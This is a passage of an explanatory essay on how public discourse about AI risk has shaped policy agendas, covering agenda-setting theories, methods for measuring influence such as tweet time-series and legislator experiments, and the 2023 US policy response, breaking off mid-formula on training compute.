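# How public discourse on AI risk has shaped policy agendas

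## Agendas, opinion and law: the terms and the main theories

Public discourse on artificial intelligence (AI) risk consists of news coverage, expert warnings, open letters, campaigns and everyday opinion about the harm AI might do, from fraud and biased hiring software to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Its effect on government falls under the study of agenda-setting, the branch of political science concerned with why officials take up some problems and leave others alone. This effect became an active question for AI in 2023, when warnings from researchers and company heads filled the news and governments responded with summits, pledges and new institutions. Since then some AI bills have become law and many have failed. People who disagree about whether public alarm contributed to these results often mean different things by a government "acting".

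The policy agenda is the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. The decision agenda is the much smaller set of proposals on which a government or legislature is about to act. Adoption comes next. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a guide for policymakers from the Washington think tank Brookings, defines it as a government picking one of several competing ideas and formally making it public policy.

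### From mention to enforcement

Governments can respond to concern about AI in ways that differ greatly in cost and force. Ranked by how far they commit a government, the main ones form a ladder:

- Mention: an official or agency refers to the problem in a speech, report or strategy.
- Hearing: a legislative committee takes evidence on it, which requires little more than a willing chair.
- Bill: a legislator introduces a draft law. Most bills go no further.
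- Voluntary pledge: companies promise a government certain conduct, with no legal penalty if they break the promise.
- Executive order: a president or governor directs the agencies below them. A successor can withdraw the order.
- Statute: a legislature passes a law and it takes effect.
- Enforcement: a regulator, prosecutor or court applies the statute to a particular company.

The rungs need not come in this order. A president can sign an executive order when no bill is before Congress, and a statute can go unenforced for years. In practice, binding law, meaning rules that create legal duties with penalties, begins at the statute rung, though an executive order can draw on powers that an older statute granted.

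In US AI policy before the chatbot boom, how often government documents mentioned an issue revealed little about what agencies planned to do. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 strategic AI documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Broad statements about ethics were common, to a degree that he thinks may be unprecedented in technology policy. But the concrete proposals were mostly traditional ones, such as research funding, military and security measures, access to datasets and a larger skilled workforce. Nearly all the documents also called for public participation, though the large majority of specific recommendations gave the work to experts from industry or government.

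Proposals stall partly because of veto points, stages at which one actor can stop a proposal that has majority support, as when a committee chair declines to schedule a vote. The number of veto points depends on the venue, the institution that decides the issue, such as a state legislature, Congress, a regulator or an international summit. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compared the problems that Americans named as most important in Gallup polls with many measures of what the federal government did. They ranked those measures by "institutional friction", the resistance that procedure adds between a public priority and a policy output. They expected public priorities to show up more clearly where friction was low, and friction accounted for most of the pattern they found. If AI is like the issues in their data, committee hearings should follow public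 worry fairly closely and statutes much less so.

### Direction, salience and whose opinion

A poll question on whether government should regulate AI more strictly measures the direction of opinion. Salience is how much the issue matters to people when they vote or judge politicians. A voter may favour strict AI rules but choose candidates entirely on the price of housing. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem comes closer to measuring salience, because AI registers only if respondents name it ahead of other problems.

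Mass opinion means the views of the general public, as expressed in polls, votes and public comments. Elite opinion means the views of people with direct access to policymakers, including scientists, company leaders, funders, editors and organised advocates. An open letter from AI researchers is elite opinion even when it leads the evening news. If a poll the next week finds the public worried and a law follows within a year, the law may be due entirely to the signatories' meetings with ministers.

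### Policy windows and focusing events

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three partly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, statistics, reports on existing programmes and sudden disasters lead people to see conditions in society as problems that government ought to solve. In the policy stream, networks of specialists work on solutions, often long before anyone in power asks for one. The ideas that last are those that seem technically and financially feasible and fit the values of the people who would have to accept them. The politics stream contains the make-up of the government, pressure from interest groups and the "national mood". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines the national mood as elected officials' perception of the public's preferences. By that definition, the mood can shift even when polls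 don't change, if officials read alarming headlines and conclude that voters are alarmed.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, try to join the three while the window is open. Most windows close unused, because attention moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. Kingdon's framework fits AI well, because people can think about the same AI problem in more than one way. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who review recent research in this tradition, describe the framework as one for such conditions of ambiguity.

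Kingdon's account implies that public fear of AI will produce law only where somebody already had a workable draft and somebody in office wanted it. The text of the law should then resemble the draft more than the fear. Where no feasible remedy exists, the problem should stay low on the agenda. Schiff tentatively offers this as one reason why privacy attracted more concrete proposals than inequality in his findings. Technical fixes seemed available for privacy, while acting on inequality would have challenged the goal of fast innovation. However, the framework is easy to fit after the event, because a historian can find a problem, a draft and a willing politician behind almost any statute. It is useful only if an observer can identify a policy window without knowing what resulted from it, and also counts the windows that closed without producing a law.

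Kingdon called a shock that pushes a problem forward a focusing event, and he used the term loosely to cover disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a scholar of disaster policy, narrowed the definition in 1997. His version, as quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, says a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm, that is or could be concentrated in a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and concluded that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda in their field. They can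 also prompt interest groups to act, often to expand the issue or contain it.

An issue can reach the agenda without producing a law. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which repeatedly capture attention but seldom change policy. They argue that shootings seldom do so because, on a bitterly contested issue, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. They also cite research finding that single events tended not to open policy windows, while accumulated experience of several events did.

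Their own case was COVID-19. The pandemic profoundly affected the news and Congress's agenda, but they decline to call it a focusing event in the classic sense because experts had expected something like it, it unfolded over months, and it had no geographical boundary. Many AI harms resemble a pandemic in that they accumulate gradually, in fraud figures or employment data. A public letter that warns of a global catastrophe also fits Birkland's definition poorly. It may alert people to a possible future harm, but that harm would fall on everyone, and Birkland had in mind harm concentrated on a definable area or community. A death or a large cyberattack that people could trace to an AI system might qualify.

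### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public perception of most domestic crises depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. It starts with a pre-problem stage, in which conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed but the public is not. A dramatic series of events then brings "alarmed discovery" and euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem soon. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them, such as the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines because some people lose heart, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, others get bored, and a newer issue is usually in its own discovery stage by then. In the last stage, the issue stays in limbo for a long time, with occasional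 revivals of interest.

Downs thought the final limbo stage differed from the start of the cycle, because institutions created during the period of alarm almost always persist and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the 1960s "War on Poverty", which was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue. A problem that has been through the cycle also gets more attention on average than one that never has. DeLeo and colleagues contrast Downs with Birkland, for whom events can bring lasting institutional change, but Downs's account of the last stage makes their views closer than this contrast suggests.

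Downs's cycle implies that concern about AI will fall even if the risk does not, starting when voters and politicians notice what they would have to give up under strict rules, and that offices set up at the peak of concern will remain afterwards. How far to trust this depends on how well AI matches the problems Downs had in mind. He said that problems that go through the cycle have three traits: they harm only a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population; the harm comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. The second trait fits AI, which has many users and rich investors. The first fits harms such as sexual deepfakes or a wrongly refused benefit claim, but fits badly with a catastrophe that would affect everyone but has not happened. The third is doubtful while new systems keep appearing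 with abilities that make news. A decline in concern after the first alarm would therefore be unsurprising, but Downs gives weak grounds for thinking that it must be permanent.

### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policies hardly change from one year to the next, while a few change enormously. Their explanation, punctuated-equilibrium theory, is based on the scarcity of attention. No government can discuss everything at once, so it leaves most issues to small communities of officials, legislators and interested parties who deal with them out of public view. When a single interest dominates such a community and a widely accepted image of the issue supports the arrangement, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. Policy monopolies resist pressure for change, and the pressure usually dies away, a process they call negative feedback.

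A policy monopoly breaks down when the image of its issue changes. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse once opponents had linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage. After such a change, newcomers feel entitled to intervene, and the issue moves up to Congress and the president, who can handle only a few matters at a time. Attention then attracts more attention, so modest causes can have large effects. When the excitement passes, the new rules and agencies remain and shape the next period of stability.

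Baumgartner and colleagues support the general pattern with the yearly percentage changes in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. Smooth adjustment to circumstances would have produced something like a bell curve. The actual distribution had a much taller peak of tiny changes than a bell curve, fewer moderate changes and more huge ones. This is good evidence that policy moves in lurches, but it is no evidence that public alarm causes them, because the distribution would have the same shape whatever had set off the large jumps.

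Baumgartner and Jones's "image" is close to an issue frame, the way an issue is defined. AI, for example, can be framed as an economic opportunity, an ethical problem or a contest with China. In the documents that Schiff read, the economic and geopolitical frames dominated, and even trustworthiness often appeared as a means of getting consumers to adopt the technology. If the theory holds for AI, rules should change little while these frames prevail and could change a great deal at once if a focus on danger displaces them. Change should also come first in the venues most open to it, since a campaign that fails in one venue can succeed in another, and American states sometimes act on problems that have not reached the national agenda. However, AI policy may be too young to have had a policy monopoly to break. The theory also does not predict when sudden change will happen, and its proponents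 state explicitly that major change requires a place on the agenda but is not guaranteed by it, because reforms often fail at the decision stage.

### The public as thermostat

So far opinion has figured only as a cause of policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied the effect in the other direction. Surveys usually ask whether government should do more or less than it does now, and the answer depends on what it does now. Write W for the amount of policy the public wants, P for the amount it has, and R for its relative preference, the demand for more. Then

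R = W − P,

and a change in R equals the change in W minus the change in P. Suppose that on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10 the public wants AI rules at 6 and the law stands at 2. Demand for more is 4. If a statute raises the law to 5, demand drops to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be.

Wlezien tested this on American opinion about spending on defence and five social programmes between the 1970s and 1991. He measured demand as the share of respondents who thought government spent too little minus the share who thought it spent too much, and compared changes in demand with changes in congressional appropriations. When appropriations rose, demand for more spending fell, both for defence and for the social programmes as a group. This requires the public to notice what government does. In the Niskanen Center podcast interview *How Does the Public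 Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and his co-author Stuart Soroka report that television and newspapers give a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, including people who pay little attention to politics.

The model applies where policy is clearly defined and salient, and AI policy has seldom been either. AI policy has no yearly budget line, for instance, that newspapers can report as up or down. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, further limit the model to partisan issues, and argue that opinion on nonpartisan questions and long cultural shifts moves in other ways. Where the model applies, a fall in demand for AI regulation after a law passes may mean that the law satisfied people. A well-publicised pledge or executive order might reduce demand in the same way while doing much less, if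 the public mistakes it for a rule.

### The causal question

To say that discourse shaped a policy means that, without the discourse, the policy would not have been adopted, or would have come at a different time or in a different form. Discourse can affect some of these and not others. After a public scare, a government that already planned to regulate AI might do so two years earlier without changing much else about the policy. Legislators might also add a clause on chatbots and children to a bill that was going to pass anyway because of a press story.

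The order of events alone does not show whether public discourse caused a policy change. A striking new AI system can alarm the public and the government separately, so that concern rises in both without either influencing the other. Officials also make news, so a hearing may be the source of the coverage that seems to have prompted it. Baumgartner and colleagues faced this problem with crime policy, which has far better records than AI policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it as the country's main problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972, after adjusting for inflation. Even with decades of data on coverage, opinion and hearings, the researchers concluded that it was impossible to say which was the primary cause.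 Statistical comparison across many issues can narrow the range of answers, and so can process tracing, which tests each link in a single case for evidence that rival explanations would not predict.

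## How influence on policy is measured

Most attempts to measure whether discourse influences AI policy compare the timing of public statements with that of politicians' statements. Other researchers run experiments on legislators, check what governments did with public comments, or reconstruct how one bill became law. An ideal method would both separate cause from coincidence and measure something close to binding law, but in AI policy so far, methods that do one well have tended to do the other badly.

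### Public and congressional tweets

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether public attention to AI predicts attention in Congress. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He used keywords to sort the tweets and articles by issue frame. Words such as "privacy", "bias" and "safe" put a text in the ethics frame, "growth" and "productivity" in the innovation frame, and "China" or "arms race" in the competition frame. A text could belong to several frames.

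Any two series that rise over three years will look related, even if they have nothing to do with each other. To guard against this, Schiff used ARIMA models, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Autoregressive" means that the model allows a series to depend on its own earlier values. "Integrated" means that it works with changes from one week to the next, which removes a steady trend. "Moving average" means that it takes account of its own recent prediction errors. The version he used for the effect of the public on Congress needed no autoregressive term, and in simplified form it is

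ΔC = β·ΔP + e + θ·e₋₁

Here ΔC is the week's change in congressional tweets, ΔP is the change in public tweets in the same week, e is the error (the part of ΔC the model cannot explain), and θ is how much of the previous week's error carries over. The quantity of interest, β, is the number of extra congressional tweets that go with each extra public tweet.

Schiff reports the result for a rise of one standard deviation in public tweeting, which is roughly the size of a typical weekly swing. Such a rise went with 1.49 more congressional tweets that week, on a base of 6.66. Dividing 1.49 by 6.66 gives 0.224, or 22.4 per cent. The results by frame were:

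| Tweets about AI | Extra congressional tweets a week | Weekly base | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation frame | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics frame | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition frame | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the two series were unrelated, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The base is somewhat doubtful, because 1,477 tweets over about 156 weeks come to roughly 9.5 a week, and Schiff does not explain why his figure is lower. On that base, an increase of 1.49 tweets would be about 16 per cent.

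Schiff concludes that public discussion of AI influences Congress only when it is general or about innovation, and that the public has no special role in drawing attention to AI's ethics. The null result for competition is convincing because the estimate is close to zero. The null result for ethics is less convincing. Calculated from the p-values, the standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) are about 0.19 tweets for innovation and 0.18 for ethics. The estimates differ by 0.20 tweets, and if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.26. So the data do not show that Congress responded less to the public on ethics than on innovation, only that the ethics effect was too small or too noisy to detect. The trends over the three years are better evidence for Schiff's conclusion. The ethics frame went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half,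 but rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent of the public's, so a surge of public tweets about AI ethics was probably not what led members of Congress to discuss it.

A larger problem with the same-week design is that a common cause, such as a product launch, could set both the public and Congress tweeting within days. Schiff's models leave out such events, and he warns against reading the ARIMA results causally. He suggests that a common cause is less likely because the results are lopsided, with a typical rise in congressional tweeting accompanied by only 2.4 per cent more public tweeting. But the estimates in both directions use the same weekly changes in the same two series, and their p-values are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002). The percentages differ mostly because a handful of congressional tweets varies far more, relative to its average, than 31,000 public ones.

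Vector autoregression (VAR) is better suited to finding out who moved first. It predicts each series from its own past and the past of all the others, so Schiff could model the public, Congress and the *Times* together, using the previous two weeks of data. The analyst then simulates a one-off jump in one series and sees how the forecasts for the others change. A jump in public tweeting raised the forecast for Congress, but a jump in congressional tweeting had no clear effect on the public. Public tweeting accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in congressional attention, and the *Times* for 4 to 5 per cent. These results aren't decisive, because same-week movement has to be attributed to one series or another, and the answer can depend on the order in which the analyst enters them. Also, when Schiff reran the simpler models using only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier,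 the effect shrank and was no longer significant.

Even if the effect were proven, it would be an effect on tweets. A congressional tweet is a mention, the first rung on the ladder from mention to enforcement, so treating the 22.4 per cent as a measure of influence over policy would skip every later rung. AI was also a rare subject, accounting for about one in 750 of the 1.1 million tweets that members sent in those years, and more than half of the members who used Twitter never brought it up.

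### Which public Congress follows

Schiff notes that his result contradicts an earlier study of 46 political issues, *Who Leads?* by Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019). They analysed 651,116 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from four samples of Americans. About 25,000 randomly chosen users represented the general public, and 10,000 users who followed at least one of five large news outlets represented the attentive public. The other two samples were 10,000 supporters of each party, defined as users who followed at least three of that party's members of Congress and none of the other party's. They also used VAR, but with daily data and seven days of history, making it much easier to tell who spoke first.

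If Democratic supporters raise the share of their tweets about an issue from zero to 10 per cent for a day, the model predicts that Democrats in Congress will devote a total of about 3 percentage points of extra attention to it over the next 15 days. The same increase by the attentive public leads to 2.25 points of extra attention, and by the general public to 2 points. Republicans in Congress also responded most to their own supporters, and gave an issue only 1.5 points of extra attention in response to the general public. Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it. Members of both parties responded to an increase of this size by Republican supporters with about 3 points of extra attention, while Republican supporters responded to the same increase by members of Congress with about 1 point.

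The gap between 2 and 3 points is small for a paper that finds "little evidence" of responsiveness to the general public. A stronger reason for that conclusion is that ordinary users talk so little about politics that a 10-point shift in the general public's attention is unlikely ever to happen, as Barberá and colleagues point out. They also found that news outlets follow party supporters more than other citizens, and that coverage predicts what members of Congress discuss. A worry common among the general public but not among partisans is therefore also less likely to reach Congress through the press.

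Schiff's results may not actually contradict the earlier study. Schiff describes the people who tweeted about AI with a hashtag between 2017 and 2019 as having a heightened stake or interest in AI, and as probably younger, more educated and more often male than the population. They resemble the attentive public in the earlier study, which Congress did follow to some extent. Neither study shows that Congress responds to what most people think about AI. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a study from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), similarly finds that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, but most of all to politically engaged partisans in their own states.

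Timing alone cannot show that one group influenced another, however fine-grained the data. Party supporters may hear a story on the radio a day before their representative mentions it. Barberá and colleagues therefore call their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

### Experiments on legislators

An experiment can rule out a common cause. If researchers randomly choose which legislators receive a message, news events affect those who receive it and those who don't alike, so any difference between the two groups beyond chance must come from the message. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran such an experiment on AI policy with an AI think tank. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and the control emails described only the think tank's background.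 The emails also framed AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical one. The researchers then recorded whether anyone at the office clicked on links to further material, registered for a webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 per cent, but the researchers treat the two as equally effective. Engagement with both was greater in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one, despite the null result for ethics in the congressional tweets. Legislators may therefore pay attention to ethical concerns when an organisation raises them directly, even if they don't pick them up from social media.

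The experiment provides strong evidence of a causal effect, but what it measured is slight. The increases are relative, so if 5 in 100 control offices had engaged, a 34 per cent increase would mean fewer than 7 in 100. In a summary for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information, but clicks and webinar sign-ups show only that offices were interested, not that they agreed. The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring influence on policy in an experiment he described to the Niskanen Center. He briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills before them, chose at random which information each received, and looked at whether it changed their positions.

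Both experiments test a direct approach by an informed organisation or adviser, which is how elite opinion usually reaches lawmakers. They provide little evidence about whether a surge in public anxiety would have the same effect. The email experiment was part of Schiff's (2022) dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, which concluded that the early US agenda on AI remained mainly expert-driven.

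### Op-eds and public comments

Researchers can also ask who takes part in the public debate. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI. Only 74 of the 318 were about AI. Three academics classified each of these by whether its main argument concerned a concrete, near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. The number of articles rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the increase came from articles on near-term risks.

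Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians 14. None of the politicians' articles was about long-term risk, and most did not argue about risk at all. Bruinsma and colleagues take this as evidence that academics rather than politicians were steering the debate. But newspaper editors choose which op-eds to print, and ministers can pursue changes to the law without publishing one. The study did not compare the articles with what the Swedish parliament or ministries later took up, so it cannot show that academics set the government's agenda. Much of the relevant decision-making was happening in the European Union, which was writing the AI law that would apply in Sweden.

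Public consultations offer a more direct test, because a government asks a question, receives dated answers and then publishes a decision. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations on AI risk in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Their university's summary, *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (GW, 2025), reports 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia, in each case far less than 0.01 per cent of the population. Colombia released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation, and the US government asked 52 highly technical sub-questions. Aaronson and Moreno found no clear changes in response to comments in the United States or Colombia, and only limited adjustments in Australia. Aaronson had also found the dialogue between officials and the public dysfunctional in an earlier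 US consultation on openly released AI models, according to the Elliott School's *The US Government's Response to Public Comment on AI* (2025).

This is good evidence that governments seldom explain what they did with comments, but weaker evidence that comments had no effect, because officials can adopt an argument without crediting it or drop a plan before publishing it. Most submissions came from academics, companies and policy insiders, so a government that had followed them closely would mainly have been following elite opinion rather than mass opinion.

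### Following a single bill

Process tracing starts from an outcome and works backwards. For example, the claim that an open letter led a legislator to introduce an AI bill fails if the legislator acted before the letter appeared. Political scientists call this a "hoop test". Passing it proves little, because many things happened after the letter. A private memo in which the legislator's staff gave the letter as the reason for the bill would be a "smoking gun", because rival explanations would not predict it.

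The weight of such evidence depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. If, for example, a memo of this kind would turn up in 30 per cent of cases in which a letter was the cause and in 3 per cent of those in which it was not, finding the memo multiplies the odds in favour of the letter by 30/3, or ten. Failing to find it multiplies them by 70/97, or about 0.72, which is only weak evidence against the claim. These percentages are invented. In practice researchers have to estimate them by judgement, which is the method's main weakness.

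*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses hearings, floor debates and votes to trace four AI regulations that American states enacted between 2019 and 2022. One was an Idaho law on the software that courts use to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that such tools could introduce racial bias, and the bill required proof that they were free of it. Opponents disputed the problem, and a witness for the state's criminal defence lawyers called the bias theoretical but the unfairness of money bail real. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, and an amendment removed the bias requirement. The legislature unanimously passed the amended bill, which opened the tools to public inspection.

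The record is clearer about why the law took the form it did than about why there was a bill at all. One of the bill's strongest advocates was the head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents an industry that these tools threatened to displace. The hearing therefore suggests that the industry may have used existing concern about biased algorithms to defend its business. Someone who knew only that reports of biased algorithms had appeared and that Idaho had then passed a law might instead credit public concern. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would take evidence about what happened before the hearing, such as who first approached the sponsor.

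Counts of hearings and witnesses are quicker to gather than full case histories. The share of hearings on an issue tends to move with public concern about it, but Barberá and colleagues point out that monthly polls cannot show which moves first. Witness lists are harder to interpret. In Jacobson and colleagues' Illinois case, a 2019 bill on AI analysis of job interviews went through its House committee without witnesses or debate and became law. At the Colorado hearings on AI in insurance pricing, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or sought radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The larger side lost on a party-line vote. Witness counts, including the much-used shares of industry and academic witnesses in Congress, show who had access to a committee but not whom the committee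 believed.

Text reuse is a more direct measure of influence on a law's content. The researcher splits an advocacy group's draft into short overlapping runs of, say, five words and searches for the same runs in bills. If the draft has 400 runs and 300 of them appear in a bill, the overlap is 75 per cent. Before trusting that figure, the researcher has to remove the stock legal phrases that most bills share and confirm that the draft came first. The method suits Kingdon's idea that a law should resemble somebody's ready-made proposal. High overlap is strong evidence that the legislator's office worked from the draft, but it does not show why the office wanted a bill. The method also misses proposals that legislative lawyers have reworded. The common-cause problem applies here too, since the advocates and the legislator may both have copied another state's law.

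### Failed bills and the years since ChatGPT

Case histories tend to start from laws that passed, because these leave fuller records and are better known. Jacobson and colleagues chose only enacted measures, partly because of the fuller records, and acknowledge that this limits their findings. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. The researchers found 19 enacted measures, only five of which regulated AI, and took their four cases from those five. If alarming news coverage preceded all five, researchers would still need to check the bills that failed, because coverage that preceded most of those as well would not explain why the five passed. The same caution applies to counts of enacted AI laws in later years.

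Much of this evidence is also old. Schiff's tweet data end in 2019, and the state cases and accompanying survey of legislators end in 2022. There is less evidence from after ChatGPT's release. The research on Swedish op-eds covers less than a year of that period, and the studies of public comments cover only a few consultations. Neither measures whether public attention influenced legislation. Schiff's keywords also had no separate category for catastrophic risk, though he notes that an "AI safety" frame that includes it gained ground in the 2020s.

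The older estimates could be too high or too low for the present. Barberá and colleagues found that members of Congress followed their supporters more closely on issues that mattered more to those supporters. If AI has become such an issue, Congress may respond to public concern more than it did in 2019. But Jacobson and colleagues argue that the early state laws passed partly because the parties had not taken fixed sides on AI, and they see signs that this is changing. If so, legislators may respond more to their supporters' worries about AI and less to everyone else's.

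## What the 2023 surge of concern changed in government

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter known as the pause letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did.

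On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter.

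By the end of 2023, the American president had ordered companies to report on their largest models, Britain had founded a public institute to test such models, and the European Union (EU) had agreed on binding rules for them. To judge whether all three resulted from the alarm, we need to know what officials had planned before the surge, what they changed after it, and what reasons the decision-makers gave.

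### The size of the surge

News coverage of AI and Google searches for it rose steeply from December 2022 into spring 2023. Google reports search interest only relative to its peak, so the data show the timing of the surge better than its size. The change in legislatures is easier to measure. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI counts mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world. Its *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) records 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, an increase of 74 per cent. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before.

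Such counts depend heavily on method. The following year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), gives only 1,557 mentions for 2023, in 75 countries, and 1,889 for 2024. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI bills from the two-year Congress that began in 2023, fewer than Stanford HAI found in that Congress's first year alone. The jump in 2023 was probably much larger than usual, but attention was already growing well before ChatGPT. Mentions in the newer series rose more than ninefold between 2016 and 2024, an average of about 32 per cent a year.

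Opinion among local US officials also shifted. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. It rose most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent, and went from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. The second survey ran in the same weeks as the extinction statement, but Hatz and colleagues cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from other influences in those 12 months. The officials also had no direct say over federal or international policy, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

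### The United States: hearing, pledges and an executive order

The US government had been working on AI for years before 2023. On 1 January 2021 Congress passed a defence bill that created a White House office to coordinate AI research and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write frameworks for managing AI risks. A former White House official interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021) called it the most substantial package of AI provisions Congress had produced so far. NIST published its framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release but two years after Congress had given it the task. In October 2022 the White House had also issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy. None of these measures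 required the developers of large general-purpose models to report anything to the government.

Congress first responded to the surge by holding hearings. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who had signed the pause letter. Altman had dined with about 60 House members the evening before. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the session by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice. Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Senators raised the proposed pause with the witnesses, but Blumenthal rejected it because the rest of the world would not stop. He still called for action, saying that Congress had failed to deal with social media in time and now faced a similar choice.

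Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had announced in mid-April that he was preparing a framework for AI legislation. Between September and December he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", at which senators heard from company heads, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights groups. At the first, attended by Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Schumer asked who thought government should play a part in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. One of the last forums was on "doomsday scenarios", so the warnings had reached the policy agenda. But in the "roadmap" that followed in May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military AI spending and left rules for the most capable models to the committees, which produced no statute on them. Hatz and colleagues blame a lack of consensus in Congress for the absence of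 a comprehensive AI law.

The White House moved faster than Congress because it didn't need a vote. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May, before either the Senate hearing or the extinction statement. On 21 July, seven companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more joined in September. The promises about specific models applied only to future models more powerful than the best then available, and a company that broke them faced no set penalty.

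President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It gave agencies well over a hundred tasks, on subjects from discrimination in housing to visas for AI researchers, and much of this continued the work of NIST and the Blueprint. The order also introduced a new reporting requirement, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies that trained, or planned to train, a "dual-use foundation model" had to report how they protected the training process and the weights, and what they found in tests that tried to make the model behave dangerously. They also had to report very large computing clusters, but they did not need permission to train or release a model.

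The duty applied, until the Commerce Department set other criteria, to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

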